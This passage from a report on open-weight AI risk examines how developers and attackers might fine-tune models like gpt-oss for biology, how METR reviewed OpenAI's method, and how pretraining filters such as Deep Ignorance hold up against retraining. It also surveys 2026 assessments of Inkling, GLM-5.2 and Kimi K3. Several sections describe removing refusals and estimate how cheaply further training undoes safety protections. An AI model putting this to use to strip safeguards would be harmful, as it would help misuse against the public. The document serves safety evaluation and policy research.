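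These results support the sceptics of domain training. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss on a broad range of tasks, and even a skilled team could improve it only modestly in one field. But the study doesn't establish an upper limit. Wallace and colleagues say their training sets were fairly small and covered an incomplete range of skills, and that more pretraining or better tools might have helped. They also warn against judging each release only by what it adds to existing models, because a series of small advances could bring open models to a dangerous level.

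### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticize its method before it finished the experiments. One of them, a nonprofit called METR that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. METR published its account in October 2025. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the recommendations, but METR's table adds up to eight, including five of the six urgent ones.

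OpenAI made the worst-case test more demanding by correcting an earlier version of the protocol test that had overstated performance, adding training closer to that test, and spelling out its assumptions about the attacker. METR had focused on the protocol test because o3 had already passed the expert baseline on the other three biology tests OpenAI was using at the time, so a good score on the fourth could have affected whether OpenAI classed a model as High.

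METR's main remaining criticism was that OpenAI hadn't published clear criteria for that classification. OpenAI replied that it weighs test results, possible threats and available safeguards together. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance, but didn't disclose them or the reasoning behind them.

Outsiders can't check where OpenAI set the threshold for a dangerous level, which weakens the study's most reassuring claim, that the modified gpt-oss was below it. The finding that the model scored below o3 on most internal tests doesn't depend on any threshold.

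METR's review was narrow. OpenAI asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the model or whether OpenAI's thresholds were sensible. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions didn't change.

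METR also points out a case that OpenAI's assumptions excluded. A biology company with more money than the hypothetical attacker might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and then release the retrained model. Anyone who downloaded it would get the capability without paying for the training.

### Keeping a subject out of the original training text

Developers can try to make specialization more expensive with a pretraining filter, which removes chosen subject matter before the model trains on it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters in *Deep Ignorance*. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, and first released its results in August 2025.

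They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models were identical except that some trained on filtered text, so differences between them can be attributed to the filter. This makes the experiment much better than a comparison of two finished products. By the compute formula, each model took about 16,000 H100-hours, or $47,000 at the late-November 2026 price.

The stronger filter removed about 8% of documents from the main training text and 9% from a final, smaller set. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on a public multiple-choice exam that serves as a harmless stand-in for hazardous biology. When they had to judge each answer without seeing the options listed together, they did no better than chance. Their general abilities barely changed. Filtering took less than 1% of the operations used in training, though the full run occupied 80 H100s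 for about a day and a half. Renting them for that long would cost roughly $8,500.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. After training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, the models improved but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model. Protections added after pretraining failed much sooner, and some broke down even when the team trained the models on unrelated text. O'Brien and colleagues say filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining as these protections.

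Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for changing behaviour. Other researchers had removed toxic text without making models reliably harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that offensive behaviour doesn't require precise knowledge, while scientific facts come from a small share of documents. If that is right, filtering is most useful in fields where specialist knowledge is hard to work out from general principles.

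Filtering did not stop the models from using information that someone supplied. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly matched the unfiltered model when they had it. This was an easy version of the task, because the supplied text always contained the answer and nothing misleading. Even so, it shows that a model can read and explain information it didn't learn in training. An additional protection could block this, but further training undid it.

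### Why OpenAI saw no clear effect

Besides filtering some harmful material out of gpt-oss's training text, OpenAI had cut several of its biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar general ability trained without that reduction. Once both models answered every question, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as expected from its general ability.

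This seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but halving a subject is very different from removing nearly all of it. Suppose five documents contain the same fact. If a developer discards half of all documents at random, the chance of losing all five is

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

A filter that catches 95% of relevant documents would remove all five with a probability of

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

Real documents don't repeat facts neatly, but removing only part of the text can leave most of the knowledge somewhere in the rest. A large model may learn a fact from only a few occurrences.

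OpenAI's comparison was also less controlled because gpt-oss and o4-mini are different models. Some other advantage of gpt-oss could have hidden a small loss from the reduced biology text. Gpt-oss is about 17 times as large as the *Deep Ignorance* models, and OpenAI had trained it extensively to reason, which may have helped it reconstruct some of what it hadn't read. O'Brien and colleagues hadn't even trained their models to follow instructions. OpenAI's tests also covered troubleshooting and other skills, while the *Deep Ignorance* exam depended more on recall.

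Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, also conclude that filtering can work, but that its results may depend heavily on how a developer does it. Several of them worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so their conclusion isn't independent. They add that precise comparisons are difficult because developers often don't disclose how much data they filtered.

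Wallace and colleagues also infer that an attacker may not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text, since halving that text did little harm. This agrees with the small gains from retraining medical models on public literature. But the team didn't test the inference, and it applies only to a model that already knows most of the subject. A model trained on thoroughly filtered data would have much more left to learn.

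*Deep Ignorance* is therefore the closest published match to the experiment proposed earlier for domain text. It lacks that experiment's strong modern model and expert grading of open-ended answers, so it can't show how quickly a leading model would fill such a gap.

### What a filter makes more expensive

The retraining in *Deep Ignorance* used very little compute. For 6.9 billion parameters and 300 million tokens:

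C = 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs

At 40% utilization, that takes about 9 hours on one H100 and costs $26. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is not much training, and that anyone able to do it could continue for longer at little extra cost. The filter withstood the retraining they tried, but their result doesn't show how much more it could withstand.

The German medical models suggest that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still have been learning when the experiment stopped at 300 million tokens. On the curve fitted to the German models' exam scores, 300 million tokens would produce only about 18% of the eventual gain. The comparison is loose, because the German text came from ordinary medical web pages, while experts chose the *Deep Ignorance* text for its relevance.

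If compute isn't the obstacle, any lasting barrier has to come from the text and the expertise needed to choose it. O'Brien and colleagues used a public collection of about 24,000 documents, which they cite as having cost over $200,000 to make, together with the related exams. They estimate that good training text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require substantial help from experts. That cost is over a thousand times the experiment's compute bill.

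These figures are rough because the $200,000 covered tests as well as text, and nobody knows how closely a collection's cost relates to its usefulness for training. The collection was also a fairly harmless substitute for truly dangerous material, which could be much harder to assemble, especially for a covert group without specialists.

EleutherAI's blog post about the work, *Deep Ignorance*, distinguishes resistance from robustness. The group doesn't expect a filter to hold up against someone with unlimited good data, but hopes it will be enough against people who have little. That is a reasonable aim. A filter would protect least against a group whose own specialists could choose the training text, and against anyone who already has a document and only wants help understanding it.

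A filter also raises an attacker's costs only if no equally capable unfiltered model is available, since the attacker could otherwise use that model instead of repairing the filtered one. Even if every developer filtered, an attacker would have no reason to spend more on repair than on training an equivalent model from scratch, which for the *Deep Ignorance* models costs about $47,000 in compute. That limit would be far higher for a leading model.

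### Whether filters hold in larger models

Nobody has published a measurement of how much retraining it would take to undo a thorough filter in a model the size of the leading open releases. A filter could be either harder or easier to undo in a larger model. Each token of retraining takes more compute, but a larger model may also learn more from each token and be better at inferring missing knowledge from related subjects.

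Evidence from smaller models is mixed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford on models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering a subject out of the pretraining data reduced performance on that subject more in larger models. This result is encouraging, but it concerns how much a model lacks at the start, not how hard it is to teach the model afterwards.

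In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured the second of these, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They filtered medical text out of the training data of models with 0.1 to 1 billion parameters, then measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. Each needed only 100,000 to 130,000 tokens, and larger models didn't need more. Training the largest model on that much text takes an H100 less than two seconds.

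The figure is about 3,000 times smaller than the 300 million tokens used in *Deep Ignorance*, which still weren't enough for the models to catch up. Most of the difference probably comes from what the two teams measured, because a model can get better at predicting text just by learning its style, but that doesn't help it answer exam questions. Glarou and Jaggi also looked for the training settings that would undo each filter fastest, and their models were much smaller. Their result doesn't mean that someone could restore expert knowledge in two seconds.

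They also tested a stronger method, periodically training the model during pretraining to do worse on medical text. Retraining the largest model then required about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, but this trend is less certain because the team changed some settings for the largest model. Even with the stronger method, the retraining would take only about half a minute on an H100.

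AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (October 26, 2026) reports that filtering the pretraining data of protein models was effective and selective, but not necessarily durable when someone trained the models further. Protein models learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary writing, so this doesn't overturn the *Deep Ignorance* result, but developers can't assume a filter will be equally durable in every kind of model.

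### Assessments of open models in 2026

OpenAI tested a model from August 2025, and both of the test's main comparisons are now out of date. Closed models are now much more capable than o3. SecureBio, which ran the outside tests of gpt-oss, reported in 2026 that leading models had surpassed its human expert baselines in biology. Open models have improved too, so the finding that a modified open model fell short of experts may no longer hold.

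The most relevant newer test concerns Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open-weight models from the American company Thinking Machines. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company says it trained versions that complied with harmful requests and tested them on biological, chemical and other dangerous subjects. These versions provided no help beyond that of existing open models. Four outside organizations also tested Inkling, one of them for dangerous knowledge and cybersecurity, and found nothing that would meaningfully increase the risk.

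This test is a useful check on what information the models can provide once they stop refusing. But Thinking Machines doesn't describe any training to improve them in a hazardous domain, and it publishes its conclusions without scores. The test is therefore little help in estimating the cost or size of a capability gain.

Government institutes have assessed stronger open models, but for other purposes. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. CAISI judged it close in overall ability to GPT-5.2, a closed model released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA, an exam of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics, compared with 95.5% for GPT-5.5.

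CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive questions about biology, but it graded the answers for compliance and detail, not accuracy. It didn't test a version without refusals or give the model any specialist training. Z.ai had reported no results for cybersecurity, safeguards or resistance to attacks that hijack the model.

Two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a still larger Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, before its developer, Moonshot AI, was due to release the weights in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only cybersecurity, as did *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, an independent evaluation by the security company Irregular. No worst-case biology test of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 appears to be public.

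| Model | Tested by | Refusals removed | Specialist training added | Biology knowledge or skill tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 2025 | OpenAI, with SecureBio | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inkling, 2026 | Thinking Machines and outside testers | Yes | None described | Yes |
| GLM-5.2, 2026 | CAISI | No | No | Only within a general science exam |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI; Irregular | – | – | No, cybersecurity only |

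The focus on cybersecurity is understandable because open models have been catching up quickly there. AISI found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. OpenAI's genomics comparisons suggested that the gap in biology may be longer. But given GLM-5.2's overall performance, an unmodified open model can probably now match or beat o3 on many of the tests OpenAI used for gpt-oss.

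In 2025, OpenAI tested whether expensive training could raise an open model to the level of o3. A current open model may already start at that level, so even a modest gain from specialist training could matter more. But better base models may also leave less for the training to add, as they seem to in medicine. Only a new test that measures the effect of removing refusals separately from any gain in capability could show which is true.

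Developers have no common obligation to run worst-case tests. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), points out that developers use their own judgement to decide on releases, with no shared standards. A developer that releases a model without testing it this way can't fix the omission later by withdrawing the model.
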